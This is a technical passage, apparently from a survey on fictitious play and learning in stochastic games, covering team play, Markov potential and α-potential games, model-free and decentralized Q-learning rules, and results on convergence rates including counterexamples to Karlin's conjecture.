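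Members of most teams must coordinate to do their best against their opponents, unlike the outer players in a star facing the center. Donmez and colleagues study one-state games in which each team m has a potential φᵐ. When one member switches actions, that member's payoff changes by the same amount as φᵐ. Each potential is a sum of pairwise terms between teams, and the potentials of all the teams add up to zero. In a team-Nash equilibrium, no team can raise its expected potential, even if all its members change their actions together.

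Ordinary fictitious play can miss this goal even with only one team. In the earlier coordination game, two players can settle on B, which gives each a payoff of 1, although A would give each 2.

Team-Fictitious Play treats teammates and opponents differently. Players form beliefs about another team by averaging its joint actions, which preserves any correlation between its members. They respond to their own teammates' last actions instead of their averages. In each round, one randomly selected member of each team reconsiders, and the others repeat their last actions. The player who reconsiders picks each action with a probability proportional to

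exp(expected payoff / τ),

where τ, the temperature, controls how often the player chooses an inferior action.

The repetition, or inertia, prevents teammates from both switching actions and still failing to match. If one player chooses A and the other B, and both respond to the other's last action at once, they are likely to swap actions. If only one of them switches, they are likely to match. Occasional inferior choices allow the team to leave an equilibrium that is good but not the best.

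With a single team, the long-run share of rounds in which the players use joint action a is proportional to exp(φ(a)/τ). In the coordination game, this gives the following results for different temperatures:

| Temperature τ | Share of rounds with both at A | Average payoff | Average number of rounds to reach A, if both start at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85.3% | 1.822 | 18 |
| 0.25 | 98.1% | 1.981 | 112 |
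| 0.1 | 99.995% | 2.000 | about 44,000 |

A lower temperature thus gives a better result eventually, but the players may need far longer to get there.

With several teams, Donmez and colleagues add up the most that each team could gain by changing its joint strategy, given the average actions of the others. They prove that with probability one, this total is eventually at most about

τ ln |A|,

where |A| is the number of action profiles for all players together. Their largest simulation had three teams of nine players, with two actions each. At τ = 0.1, the bound for a game of that size is about 1.87. In a second version of the rule, each member reconsiders independently with a fixed probability. This requires less coordination but adds an error that vanishes as the probability tends to zero.

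The proof divides time into long blocks and compares actual play with what would happen if beliefs stayed fixed within each block. With fixed beliefs, a team's actions form a Markov chain that soon approaches a smoothed best reply by the whole team. In actual play, beliefs change so little within a late block that the team's behavior is nearly the same. Each team therefore acts almost like a single player in a zero-sum polymatrix game, so the proof can finish with a version of Harris's function for smoothed best replies.

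In simulations with two teams of four players, the rule came close to a team-Nash equilibrium. Smoothed fictitious play, in which players also average their teammates' past actions, did not. Neither did multiplicative weights, a standard learning algorithm. Teams learned faster when their members coordinated explicitly than when they had to learn to coordinate.

Donmez and colleagues also extend the rule to Markov games with a fixed number of steps. Players keep separate beliefs, payoff estimates and records of their teammates' last actions for each state and step. The paper doesn't prove that this extension converges, but in a simulation with two teams of two players, two states and ten steps, the teams' possible gains fell nearly to zero.

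One obstacle to a proof is that only the stage payoffs are guaranteed to have team potentials. As in identical-interest games, teammates with private estimates can disagree about which states are worth reaching.

### Potentials for a whole stochastic game

The same obstacle arises without teams. A stochastic game is a Markov potential game if there is a function Ψ(s, π) of the starting state and the players' stationary strategies that satisfies

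Ψ(s, π̃ⁱ, π⁻ⁱ) − Ψ(s, πⁱ, π⁻ⁱ) = Vⁱ(s, π̃ⁱ, π⁻ⁱ) − Vⁱ(s, πⁱ, π⁻ⁱ)

for every player i, every state s and all strategies. Here Vⁱ is player i's expected discounted payoff for the whole game. When a single player changes strategy, the potential has to change by the same amount as that player's total payoff.

A potential for the stage payoffs in every state is not enough, as the following game with γ = 1/2 shows.

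| State | Choices | Stage payoffs (player 1, player 2) | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Heads or tails | 0, 0 | Y if the choices match, Z if they differ |
| Y | None | 2, 0 | X |
| Z | None | 0, 2 | X |

No action changes any stage payoff, so a constant function is a potential for the stage game in every state. But in state X, player 1 wants to match and player 2 wants to differ, as in matching pennies. If both always choose heads, player 2 gains 4/3 in total by switching to tails. Player 1 then gains 4/3 by switching to tails, player 2 by switching back to heads, and player 1 by switching back to heads. Both players are now choosing heads again, but a Markov potential would have to rise with each of the four switches, so none exists.

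Transitions can recreate any other matrix game in the same way. Suppose each player has three actions in state X, and each possible next state pays 1 to player 1, 1 to player 2, or nothing to either. The auxiliary game at X can then have the same incentives as Shapley's 3×3 game. If the players start with estimates of the next states' continuation payoffs that are correct relative to one another, and update the estimates for all states together, these incentives do not change. The players' beliefs can then cycle forever, even though the stage payoffs in every state have a potential.

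Stage potentials do combine into a Markov potential under additional conditions. Let Φ(s, a) be a potential for the stage payoffs in every state, so that

rⁱ(s, a) = Φ(s, a) + dⁱ(s, a⁻ⁱ).

Player i's current action does not affect the current value of the extra term dⁱ, but it may affect later values by changing the state. If no player can influence the expected discounted total of their own extra term, the expected discounted total of Φ is a Markov potential.

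In the team games from the section on identical interests, the extra terms are constants, so this condition holds. It also holds if no player's actions affect the transitions. Players can then ignore the continuation payoffs and use ordinary fictitious play in each state, which converges in every state that play keeps visiting.

With a single controller, Φ can be the controller's stage payoff. The condition then holds under the assumption in Sayin, Zhang and Ozdaglar's corollary, described earlier, so their theorem already covers a class of Markov potential games.

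In general, a Markov potential compares the payoffs of complete stationary strategies. Players who learn state by state respond to auxiliary games based on estimates that may not match any such strategies, so a potential for the whole game does not immediately prove convergence. Liang and colleagues list *Fictitious play in Markov potential games*, a 2026 working paper by Unlu, Bitar and Parise, among the works that extend the convergence of fictitious play to stochastic games.

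If players instead take turns replacing their whole strategies with better ones, every change raises the potential. *Analyzing Best-Response Dynamics for Cooperation in Markov Potential Games* (Chen et al., 2026) uses this method to extend convergence results from single-agent reinforcement learning. Taking turns avoids the losses from simultaneous changes, but players have to agree on whose turn it is.

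### Games that almost have a potential

Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Markov α-Potential Games*, find few real-world examples of games that provably have an exact Markov potential, and instead measure how far a game is from having one. For a candidate function Ψ, they find the largest difference between the change in Ψ and the change in a player's total payoff when that player switches strategies. The game's α is the smallest value of this largest difference across all suitable Ψ, so exact Markov potential games have α = 0. This α is a different quantity from the belief step size.

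Guo and colleagues prove that every finite stochastic game has a function that attains its α. If a strategy profile maximizes this function from every starting state, no player can gain more than α by deviating.

The result is useful only when α is small. In the game with states X, Y and Z, the four changes of strategy raise the players' payoffs by 16/3 in total, while the changes in any candidate potential sum to zero. For at least one of the four, the change in payoff must therefore differ from the change in the potential by 4/3 or more. No player's total payoff can vary by more than 4/3, so a constant function achieves this bound and α is 4/3. With α this large, every strategy profile meets the result's standard.

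The measure is more informative for games that are close to identical-interest games. Suppose each player's stage payoff differs from a common payoff r by at most κ, and let Ψ be the expected discounted total of r. A change of strategy can then alter the difference between a player's expected discounted payoff and Ψ by at most 2κ/(1 − γ), so α is no larger than this. With κ = 0.01 and γ = 0.8, the bound is 0.1. Guo and colleagues also obtain a bound that grows in proportion to the differences between the players' payoffs.

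Guo and colleagues also study Markov congestion games, in which players choose resources such as roads, and the payoffs and next state depend on how heavily each resource is used. The stage payoffs always have a potential. Each of the N players accounts for 1/N of the total use, so when N is large, no player has much influence on the next state. If the transition probabilities change gradually with use, the bound on α grows in proportion to the number of states and the number of resources, and falls as N increases.

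Guo and colleagues analyze two learning methods, gradient ascent and a method in which one player at a time makes a smoothed improvement, neither of which is fictitious play. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026) examines the case in which Ψ is the discounted total of a function Φ(s, a). Players who update their strategies using estimates of how their actions affect this total can improve Ψ without an error from α. The error enters only in the last step of the analysis, which relates improvements in Ψ to what the players could gain by deviating.

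### Players who control their own movements

In *Fictitious Play in Product Markov Games With Kullback-Leibler Control Cost*, Nakhleh, Aydin and colleagues (2025) study games in which all players can influence the next state simultaneously. Each player controls how their own local state, such as a position on a grid, changes. Given the current states of all players, these changes are independent, so the probability of the next joint state is the product of the players' own transition probabilities. These products generally do not have the additive form that Park and colleagues require.

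Players choose their transition probabilities directly and minimize an expected discounted cost. One part of the cost depends on the state. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the chosen probabilities q are from a default p:

Σ q(x′) ln[q(x′) / p(x′)],

where the sum runs over the player's possible next positions x′. If C(x′) is the expected future cost from position x′, given the player's beliefs about the others, the best choice makes q(x′) proportional to

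p(x′) exp(−γ C(x′)).

For example, if two positions are equally likely by default and one has a discounted future cost 1 lower than the other, the player should move there with probability 0.73. The best reply is unique and changes smoothly with the estimated costs, whereas in an ordinary matrix game it can jump from one action to another.

In this version of fictitious play, each player finds a best reply for the whole discounted problem, given beliefs about the other players' strategies. Players update these beliefs from the states they observe. Nakhleh and colleagues prove that the process converges to a Nash equilibrium of the product Markov game. They also report convergence in simulations where several players looked for short paths across a grid while avoiding collisions.

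## Learning without knowing payoffs or transitions

Most of the rules described so far require players to know the payoff function and the transition probabilities. A firm that enters an unfamiliar market knows neither and has to learn from experience. Model-free learning rules rely only on such experience. In all of these rules, players see the current state and their own payoffs, and in some they must also see the other players' actions.

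### Filling in the payoff table from experience

Sayin, Parise and Ozdaglar give a model-free version of their rule for players who see the opponent's actions. Beliefs change as before. Suppose that action profile a in state s gives player i the payoff rⁱₖ and leads to state s′. Player i then updates a single entry of the Q-function:

Q̂ⁱ(s, a) ← Q̂ⁱ(s, a) + β_c [ rⁱₖ + γ v̂ⁱ(s′) − Q̂ⁱ(s, a) ],

where c now counts how often the players have chosen a in s. The state that actually came next replaces the average over all possible next states. In the earlier two-state game, for example, suppose that player 1 already has the correct continuation payoffs, 1.4 for A and 5.4 for B. When both players choose their first action in A, the new target is 1 + ½ × 5.4 = 3.7 if play moves to B and 1.7 if it stays in A. Play moves to B three quarters of the time, so the targets average 3.2, the correct entry.

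A player who always plays a best reply may never correct some of their estimates. If player 1 underestimates an action badly enough, they never take it and so never see a payoff that would raise the estimate. Each player therefore chooses an action uniformly at random with a small probability ε, and otherwise plays a best reply. On every visit to a state, each action profile then has a probability of at least ε²/(|A¹||A²|), where |Aⁱ| is the number of player i's actions. With four actions per player and ε = 0.02, as in the three-state simulation, this lower bound is 1 in 40,000.

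The theorem for this version adds three conditions on the step sizes:

- Σ α_c² and Σ β_c² are finite.
- β_c decreases from each count to the next.
- β at count mc, rounded down, divided by α_c tends to zero for every m above 0 and up to 1.

The finite sums make the noise from random actions and transitions average out. They exclude the belief step 1/√(c + 1) used in earlier examples but allow 1/(c + 1)^0.51. The last condition is there because belief steps depend on the number of visits to the state, while payoff steps depend on how often a particular profile has occurred there, which may be far less often. In the simulation, a profile that occurs once in 40,000 visits would have a payoff step of about 0.04 after a million visits, about 44 times the belief step. The payoff step would become smaller than the belief step only after about 2.5 billion visits.

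If play also visits every state infinitely often, then with probability one the most that either player could gain by deviating from the average strategies is, in the long run, at most

2εD(1 + γ)² / [γ(1 − γ)³],

where D is the sum of the two players' largest absolute stage payoffs, divided by 1 − γ. The error in the Q-estimates is at most εD(1 + γ)/(1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.8 and ε = 0.02, the settings where the simulation converged, the first bound is 20.25D. This is uninformative because no player can ever gain more than D. If stage payoffs lie between −R and R, total payoffs lie between −R/(1 − γ) and R/(1 − γ), which are D apart. The first bound becomes informative only when ε is below about 0.001. The bound on the Q-estimates is 0.9D, which is hardly better, since these errors cannot exceed D in the long run either.

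The proof bounds the players' disagreement, then the error in their Q-estimates and then their possible gains, dividing by 1 − γ each time. At γ = 0.8, these three divisions alone multiply the error by 125. Sayin, Parise and Ozdaglar remark that players could reach an exact equilibrium by exploring less and less at a suitable rate, but their theorem covers only a fixed ε.

### Smooth best replies

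Players can also explore by using smoothed best replies, as in the smooth fictitious play of Baudin and Laraki. If q(a) is the expected payoff of the player's action a in the auxiliary stage game against the current beliefs, the player chooses the mixed action y that maximizes

Σ y(a) q(a) + τ h(y),

where h is a bonus for randomness and τ > 0 is its weight. A common choice for h is the entropy, −Σ y(a) ln y(a). A slight increase in y(a) then changes the total at the rate q(a) − τ(1 + ln y(a)). At the maximum this rate must be the same for all actions, which gives the logit formula that Team-Fictitious Play also uses:

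y(a) = exp(q(a)/τ) / Σ exp(q(b)/τ),

where the sum runs over the player's actions b. In state A of the two-state game, a player 1 who expects player 2 to mix evenly expects 1.7 from the first action and 1.2 from the second. Player 1 then chooses the first action with probability 0.99 if τ is 0.1, and 0.62 if τ is 1. Costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones, whereas a player who explores completely at random makes both equally often.

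Smoothing also makes a player harder to exploit. An opponent who knows that a player uses ordinary fictitious play can work out the next action and, in matching pennies, win every round. In games with one state, a player who uses the smooth rule does nearly as well in the long run as they would have by always playing the best single action against the same opponents. Baudin and Laraki leave to future work whether anything similar holds in stochastic games.

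In their model-free version, the players see one another's actions and estimate the model explicitly. For each state and action profile, a player averages the payoffs received there and records how often each next state followed. These averages, r̂ⁱ and p̂, replace the true values in the auxiliary payoffs:

f̂ⁱ(s, a) = r̂ⁱ(s, a) + γ Σ p̂(s′ | s, a) uⁱ(s′).

After round n, for every state s, the player moves uⁱ(s) a fraction κ/(n + 1) of the way toward the payoff of the average actions, including the bonus. The observed payoffs may contain random noise as long as it averages to zero.

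An explicit model takes more memory than a Q-function. With three states and 16 action profiles, a player stores 48 average payoffs and 144 transition frequencies for the model, compared with 48 entries for a Q-function. But a player with a model can reuse old observations whenever continuation payoffs change, whereas under the sampled rule, a Q-function entry stays out of date until the same profile recurs.

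### Regularized and exact equilibria

The smooth rule leads to a regularized equilibrium, which is a stationary equilibrium of the game with the bonus added to every stage payoff. Baudin and Laraki prove that the average actions converge with probability one to the set of these equilibria in ergodic identical-interest games. In ergodic zero-sum games, the average actions come within a constant times κ of this set, provided the players start from the same initial values. The results hold whether or not the players know the model.

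The players still need to know whether the game is zero-sum or identical-interest. To keep the modified game zero-sum, player 1's bonus must be the negative of player 2's, so each player has to subtract the opponent's entropy when valuing a state. In an identical-interest game, each player has to add the opponent's entropy instead. Baudin and Laraki also suggest that players in a zero-sum game could remove the remaining error by lowering κ whenever the total possible gain from deviating becomes small enough. A player who sees only their own payoffs can compute this total only by assuming that the opponent's payoffs are the negative of their own.

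With entropy bonuses, the distance from an exact equilibrium is easy to bound. The total bonus at any step varies by at most τ ln |A|, where |A| is the number of action profiles. Nobody can gain by deviating once the bonus is included, so without it nobody can gain more than

τ ln |A| / (1 − γ).

For two players with four actions each and γ = 0.8, this is about 13.9τ. To guarantee that neither player can gain more than 0.1, τ has to be about 0.007. A player would then choose an action that is worse by 0.1 only about a millionth as often as the best one, which leaves very little exploration.

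Increasing τ can change which equilibria exist. In the earlier coordination game, matching on A gives each player 2 and matching on B gives each player 1. With τ = 0.25, the game still has a regularized equilibrium near B, where each player chooses A with probability 0.024. With τ = 1, the only regularized equilibrium has each player choosing A with probability 0.80. The players can no longer get stuck at B, but they often fail to match and average about 1.33 per round, compared with the 2 they would get by always matching on A. Baudin and Laraki leave open whether players who gradually reduce τ to zero would reach exact equilibria.

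### Players who see only their own payoffs

All of these players form beliefs by watching their opponents. In *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games*, Sayin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) study players who see only the current state and their own payoffs, and who may not know they have an opponent. Such players cannot observe the opponent's actions, so they never know which action profile has occurred and cannot fill in a table with one entry per profile.

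To choose an action, however, a player needs only the expected payoff of each of their own actions,

qⁱ(s, aⁱ) = Σ π⁻ⁱ(s, a⁻ⁱ) Qⁱ(s, aⁱ, a⁻ⁱ),

called the local Q-function. It combines the belief and the payoff table into one number per action. In a game with one state, even ordinary fictitious play can take this form, as Arslantas and colleagues point out. When the belief moves a fraction α of the way toward the opponent's latest action a⁻ⁱₖ, the expected payoff of every action aⁱ moves the same fraction of the way toward what aⁱ would have earned against it:

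q(aⁱ) ← q(aⁱ) + α [ r(aⁱ, a⁻ⁱₖ) − q(aⁱ) ].

A player who sees only their own payoff knows r(aⁱ, a⁻ⁱₖ) for the action they took, but not for the others. In decentralized Q-learning, the player updates only the estimate for that action, and compensates by taking a larger step:

q̂ⁱ(s, aⁱ) ← q̂ⁱ(s, aⁱ) + min{1, α_c / yⁱ(aⁱ)} [ rⁱₖ + γ v̂ⁱ(s′) − q̂ⁱ(s, aⁱ) ].

Here yⁱ(aⁱ) is the probability that the player chose the action, usually given by the logit formula. If a player takes an action on a tenth of all visits, each update is ten times as large, so on average the estimate moves as far per visit as if the player had updated it every time. Leslie and Collins used this correction in 2005 for games with one state. Without it, the estimates for rare actions would reflect much older play by the opponent than the estimates for common actions, so the player would in effect hold a different belief about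 the opponent for each action.

The player also keeps a continuation-payoff estimate for each state and updates it on every visit:

v̂ⁱ(s) ← v̂ⁱ(s) + β_c [ Σ yⁱ(aⁱ) q̂ⁱ(s, aⁱ) − v̂ⁱ(s) ].

The local Q-function can change because the opponent's play or the continuation payoffs have changed, and the player cannot tell which. Two-timescale learning keeps the continuation payoffs nearly fixed, so q̂ⁱ mainly tracks the opponent's behavior.

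Sayin, Zhang and colleagues prove that in zero-sum games, if τ tends to a positive limit, the estimated values come within a constant times that limit of the equilibrium values. This result assumes only that some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other, because smoothing ensures that players sometimes take those actions. They also prove that if τ tends to zero, the estimated values converge to the equilibrium values, and weighted averages of the players' smoothed replies approach an exact equilibrium. This second result assumes that play can reach every state within a fixed number of steps whatever the players do.

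τ also has to fall very slowly, roughly like 1/ln c. If it fell faster, the probabilities of inferior actions could shrink so quickly that the corrected steps α_c / yⁱ(aⁱ) would not tend to zero.

A simulation of the first case used five states, three actions per player, γ = 0.6 and stage payoffs between −1 and 1, with τ falling toward 0.0002. If we set the constant λ in the proof close to 1, the theorem limits the long-run error in the values to about 0.007 and the possible gain from deviating to about 0.05. Both bounds are small compared with total payoffs, which can be as large as 2.5. But τ fell roughly as 45,000/c, so after a million visits to a state it would still be about 0.045, more than 200 times its limit. The estimated values still approached the equilibrium values. *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2023) gives another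 rule for players with this little information and relaxes the assumptions about how play moves between states.

### Playing the average strategy

In 2022 Baudin and Laraki called it a challenging open problem to design a rule that converges in both ergodic zero-sum and identical-interest games and does not require players to know each other's actions. The actor-dual-critic dynamics of Donmez and colleagues come close to solving it, since they converge to approximate equilibria in both classes.

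In reinforcement learning, an actor is the strategy a player uses and a critic is an estimate of how good actions or states are. Each player here has an actor πⁱ, a fast critic qⁱ for their own actions and a slow critic vⁱ for the states. All probabilities start out equal and all payoff estimates start at zero. After taking action aⁱ in state s, receiving rⁱₖ and seeing the next state s′, player i makes three updates:

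1. The fast critic changes for the state and action just used:

   qⁱ(s, aⁱ) ← qⁱ(s, aⁱ) + (ηₖ / πⁱ(aⁱ | s)) [ rⁱₖ + γ vⁱ(s′) − qⁱ(s, aⁱ) ].

2. The actor changes in every state z:

   πⁱ(z) ← πⁱ(z) + αₖ [ bⁱ(z) − πⁱ(z) ].

3. The slow critic changes in every state z:

   vⁱ(z) ← vⁱ(z) + βₖ [ Σ πⁱ(a | z) qⁱ(z, a) − vⁱ(z) ].

The reply bⁱ(z) gives probability 1 − ε to the action with the highest qⁱ(z, a) and spreads the remaining ε evenly over all actions. The right-hand side of each update uses the old values. The step sizes are ηₖ = (k + 1)^(−ρ₁), αₖ = (k + 1)^(−ρ₂) and βₖ = 1/(k + 1), with ½ < ρ₁ < ρ₂ < 1. For identical-interest games, the exponents must also satisfy ρ₂ ≥ 1.5ρ₁ and ρ₁ + ρ₂ > 1.5.

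In fictitious play, only the opponents track a player's average strategy, and the player always plays the latest best reply. Here the players track their own averages and draw their actions from them, so the theorem applies to the strategies they use at each step. In matching pennies, for example, they would come close to tossing coins instead of alternating between ever longer runs of heads and tails. In a coordination game, players using fictitious play can mismatch at every step even though their average strategies imply that they match half the time. Drawing actions independently from those averages prevents this.

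In zero-sum games, as in identical-interest games, a player can gain at most 2εR/(1 − γ)² by deviating, where R is the largest absolute expected stage payoff. Donmez and colleagues derive this bound by treating exploration as part of the game. The players choose actions without exploring, but each chosen action has probability ε of being replaced by a random one. In this modified game, the players approach an exact equilibrium.

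In the original game, a player could still gain by ceasing to explore. This would change the expected stage payoff by at most 2εR and the discounted continuation payoff by at most 2εγR/(1 − γ). These limits add up to 2εR/(1 − γ) at each step, and to the stated bound over the whole game. With γ = 0.8 and ε = 0.02, the bound equals R, a tenth of the largest possible gain. Sayin, Parise and Ozdaglar's bound for their own rule is 202.5R in a zero-sum game with the same settings.

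The proof for zero-sum games is only a sketch. It omits a term of order ε² from the modified payoffs, but this seems harmless. Each modified payoff is an average of the original ones, so the contraction argument still works with the term included.

In a two-player zero-sum version of the experiment described earlier, the possible gain again fell below the bound of 0.1 within ten million steps, on average over ten runs. The rule performed about as well as decentralized Q-learning. But the experiments do not really test the separation of speeds that the proof uses. The actor's step was (k + 1)^(−0.95), and the slow critic's was 10/(k + 1), capped at 1. After ten million steps, the slow critic's step is still more than four times the actor's, and it would become smaller only after about 10²⁰ steps. The rule evidently also works under conditions that the theorem does not cover.

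### What remains of fictitious play

| Rule | Players see others' actions | What each player keeps | How players choose | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sayin, Parise and Ozdaglar, model-free | Yes | Beliefs and a Q-function | Best reply, with random exploration | Approximate equilibrium in zero-sum games |
| Baudin and Laraki, model-free | Yes | Beliefs, a model of the game and state values | Smooth best reply | Regularized equilibrium in identical-interest games, and approximately in zero-sum games |
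| Sayin, Zhang and colleagues | No | Expected payoffs of own actions and state values | Smooth best reply | Approximate or exact equilibrium in zero-sum games |
| Donmez and colleagues | No | The same, and their own average strategy | Draw from the average strategy | Approximate equilibrium in zero-sum and identical-interest games |

All four rules are still based on best replies to past experience, and none requires players to observe anyone else's payoffs. Players can also learn to do well against an opponent whose strategy converges. Sayin, Zhang and colleagues prove this for their rule when the opponent's limiting strategy uses every action, with the same distinction between approximate and exact results.

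However, the players now have to randomize, which players in ordinary fictitious play never have to do. The last two rules also remove explicit beliefs about opponents, which saves a lot of memory in large games. With ten players who have three actions each, a table of action profiles has 59,049 entries per state, while the local Q-function has three.

### Players who learn in different ways

These theorems again assume that all players follow the same rule with the same step sizes. But Arslantas and colleagues cite laboratory experiments by Cheung and Friedman in which people differed considerably in how heavily they weighted recent observations.

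Different step sizes do not prevent convergence in a zero-sum game with one state. Suppose that player 2's belief about player 1 changes at d times the speed of player 1's belief about player 2, where d is at most 1:

π̇¹ = d(b¹ − π¹) and π̇² = b² − π².

In place of Harris's function, Sayin and Cetiner use one that measures each player's expected best-reply payoff relative to the minimax value. Call this difference Δⁱ. It is never negative, and both differences are zero only in equilibrium. With the weighted sum V = dΔ¹ + Δ², both changes have the same factor d:

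dV/dt = d[Q¹(b¹, b²) − Q¹(b¹, π²)] + d[Q²(b¹, b²) − Q²(π¹, b²)].

In a zero-sum game, the terms with both best replies cancel, as do the two minimax values, leaving −d(Δ¹ + Δ²). V therefore falls until the beliefs form an equilibrium. The result requires the ratio of the players' step sizes to have a positive limit, so it does not cover the case where one player uses 1/c^0.6 and the other uses 1/c^0.7.

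With several states, the players' Q-estimates can disagree, and the weighted function bounds the disagreement less tightly. Let d_α and d_β be the limiting ratios of the slower player's step size to the faster player's, for beliefs and payoff estimates respectively. The bound on the sum of the continuation payoffs grows by a factor of 1/d_α, and unequal payoff steps add another factor of 1/d_β. Discounting has to outweigh both factors, so γ must be below d_α d_β, the condition given earlier. Sayin and Cetiner tested ratios of 0.9 and 0.95, whose product is 0.855, in a game with γ = 0.8, and the estimates converged. They give no example in which learning fails when γ exceeds d_α d_β, so the condition may be stricter than necessary.

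Arslantas and colleagues study a family of rules in which each player sees the opponent's action with some fixed probability, which may be 0 or 1. A player who knows the payoffs and sees the opponent's action updates the expected payoffs of all their own actions. Otherwise, the player updates only the expected payoff of the action they took, using the corrected step of decentralized Q-learning. One player could know the whole game and always play an exact best reply, while the other sees only their own payoffs and explores.

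Arslantas and colleagues prove that in one-state games, both players' estimates approach the true expected payoffs against the opponent's average action, even if a player never sees the opponent's actions. If the game is zero-sum, the average actions then approach an equilibrium, or a smoothed one if either player uses smooth replies. The result extends to irreducible zero-sum stochastic games, but the discount factor must be small enough if the players' step sizes differ.

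The family does not include the rule in which players fill in a Q-function from samples. Under that rule, a player can fill in the whole Q-function only if the opponent keeps trying every action, which an opponent who always plays best replies may not do.

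## How fast the process converges

The main convergence theorems for stochastic games give no rate. Sayin, Parise and Ozdaglar assume that β/α tends to zero and that play keeps returning to every state, but the ratio may fall arbitrarily slowly and the visits may be arbitrarily rare. The result that links discrete rounds to continuous time also shows only that errors eventually vanish. *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) points out that the Lyapunov function in the proof also shows that the players' disagreement disappears, but not how quickly.

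Slow payoff updates also delay convergence. Suppose a game has one state and all of a player's Q-estimates are too high by the same amount. Each update multiplies this error by 1 − (1 − γ)β. With β_c = 1/(c + 1), the error after c visits is proportional to c^(−(1−γ)), so for γ = 0.8 the player needs 100,000 times as many visits to reduce the error to a tenth. If beliefs are plain averages, the condition on β/α requires even smaller payoff steps, and the error shrinks more slowly than any power of c.

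This error does not affect anyone's choices, because with one state the rule reduces to ordinary fictitious play. So if beliefs are plain averages, no bound that covers all stochastic games can be better than the worst rate of ordinary fictitious play.

### Why the rate depends on switches

In zero-sum games, researchers usually measure progress by the gap V, the total amount the players could gain by replacing their average actions with best replies. Multiplying V by the number of rounds t gives the total gap used in Robinson's proof. The total gap stays the same while both players repeat their actions. When a player switches, it can grow by at most a fixed amount, because in discrete rounds a player always switches slightly too late.

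In continuous time, players switch at the exact moment of indifference, so the total gap never grows and V falls like 1/t. Harris's equation, dV/ds = −V with s = ln t, gives the same rate. But Wang (2025) notes in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* that Harris's argument gives no finite-time rate for discrete rounds, where the speed of convergence depends heavily on how often the players switch.

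In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if both players start with rock and break ties in a fixed order, they play the three actions in runs of 1, 3, 5, 7 rounds and so on. The first n runs take n² rounds, and the total gap grows by about 4/3 per run, so V is about 4/(3√t) after t rounds. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that V shrinks at least as fast as a constant times 1/√t in every finite zero-sum game.

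### Karlin's conjecture

Robinson's proof guarantees only a much slower rate. If one player has m actions and the other has n, V is at most a constant times t^(−1/(m+n−2)).

The exponent comes from her induction on the size of the matrix. Suppose that the total gap in the smaller games grows like T^(1−1/k) over T rounds. With blocks of length T, the total gap in the larger game after t rounds is at most of order

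T + (t/T) × T^(1−1/k).

The first term covers the last block in which every action is a best reply at some moment, and the second covers the growth in all later blocks. Choosing T = t^(k/(k+1)) makes both terms equal to t^(k/(k+1)), so V is of order t^(−1/(k+1)). Each additional action raises k by 1. In a 10×10 game, V is of order t^(−1/18), so halving the guaranteed gap takes 2¹⁸ = 262,144 times as many rounds.

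*A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (Daskalakis and Pan, 2014) showed that the actual rate can get worse with every additional action if the players may break ties in the way that most slows convergence. In the paper's game, each player chooses one of n actions, and player 1 wins 1 if the choices match and nothing otherwise. With this tie-breaking, V can shrink as slowly as t^(−1/n), while Robinson's bound for a game of this size is t^(−1/(2n−2)).

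Suppose there are three actions, player 1 has used all of them equally often, and player 2 has used action 3 most. Player 1 plays action 3, while player 2 uses actions 1 and 2 until player 2's three counts are equal. Ties then allow both players to use only actions 1 and 2, as in a new two-action game, until player 1's counts are equal again. If the total gap is G, this cycle takes a number of rounds proportional to G and adds about √G to the gap. G therefore grows by about 1/√G per round and is of order t^(2/3) after t rounds, so V is of order t^(−1/3).

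This result depends on how players break ties. Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono (2019), in *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices*, proved Karlin's rate for the same game, and for all diagonal payoff matrices, when players always choose the first of their tied actions. A weaker form of the conjecture, in which players follow a fixed tie-breaking rule or never face ties, remained open.

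Wang disproved the weaker form in 2025 with a 10×10 game that has no ties after the first round. Nine of the actions form three linked copies of rock-paper-scissors. Play stays in one copy for a long time before moving to the next, and the links between the copies make the total gap grow as if each copy were starting over. V is eventually about 0.37/t^(1/3). Reducing it to 0.001 takes roughly 50 million rounds, compared with 1.8 million in ordinary rock-paper-scissors.

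In November 2026, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono proved in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* that no fixed c > 0 guarantees that V falls at least as fast as order t^(−c) in every zero-sum game. For every k ≥ 2, they construct a game with (k + 1)² − 5 actions per player in which V is of order t^(−1/k). This gives t^(−1/3) with 11 actions and t^(−1/4) with 20. The players start with a prescribed action, and every later best reply is unique.

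The 11-action game again contains rock-paper-scissors. In stage q, the players go through q cycles of it, starting with roughly the qth. This takes on the order of q² rounds and raises the total gap by about q. They then play a series of extra actions, which return the relative payoffs of rock, paper and scissors to those of an earlier cycle without lowering the total gap. The next stage therefore repeats many of the shorter cycles, in which the players switch more often. After q stages, the number of rounds is of order q³ and the total gap is of order q², so V is of order 1/q, or t^(−1/3). Applying the same construction to this game gives t^(−1/4), and so on.

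Karlin's conjecture is therefore false in both forms, although the slow games are specially designed. For n actions, the exponent in the new games is about 1/√n, but it can be as small as 1/n when ties can be broken in any way. Abernethy and colleagues leave open whether games without ties can be that slow, and which properties of a game guarantee Karlin's rate. The conjecture also remains open for random payoff matrices, where the rate seemed to hold in preliminary simulations by Daskalakis and Pan.

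### Long delays in common-payoff games

When both players receive the same payoff, fictitious play can be slow for a different reason. Once the players settle on a pure equilibrium, their average actions approach it like 1/t, but they may take extremely long to get there. Panageas, Patris and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games*, construct games in which the payoffs form a spiral. With six actions per player, the common payoffs are:

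| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 | Column 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 4 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Row 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Row 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

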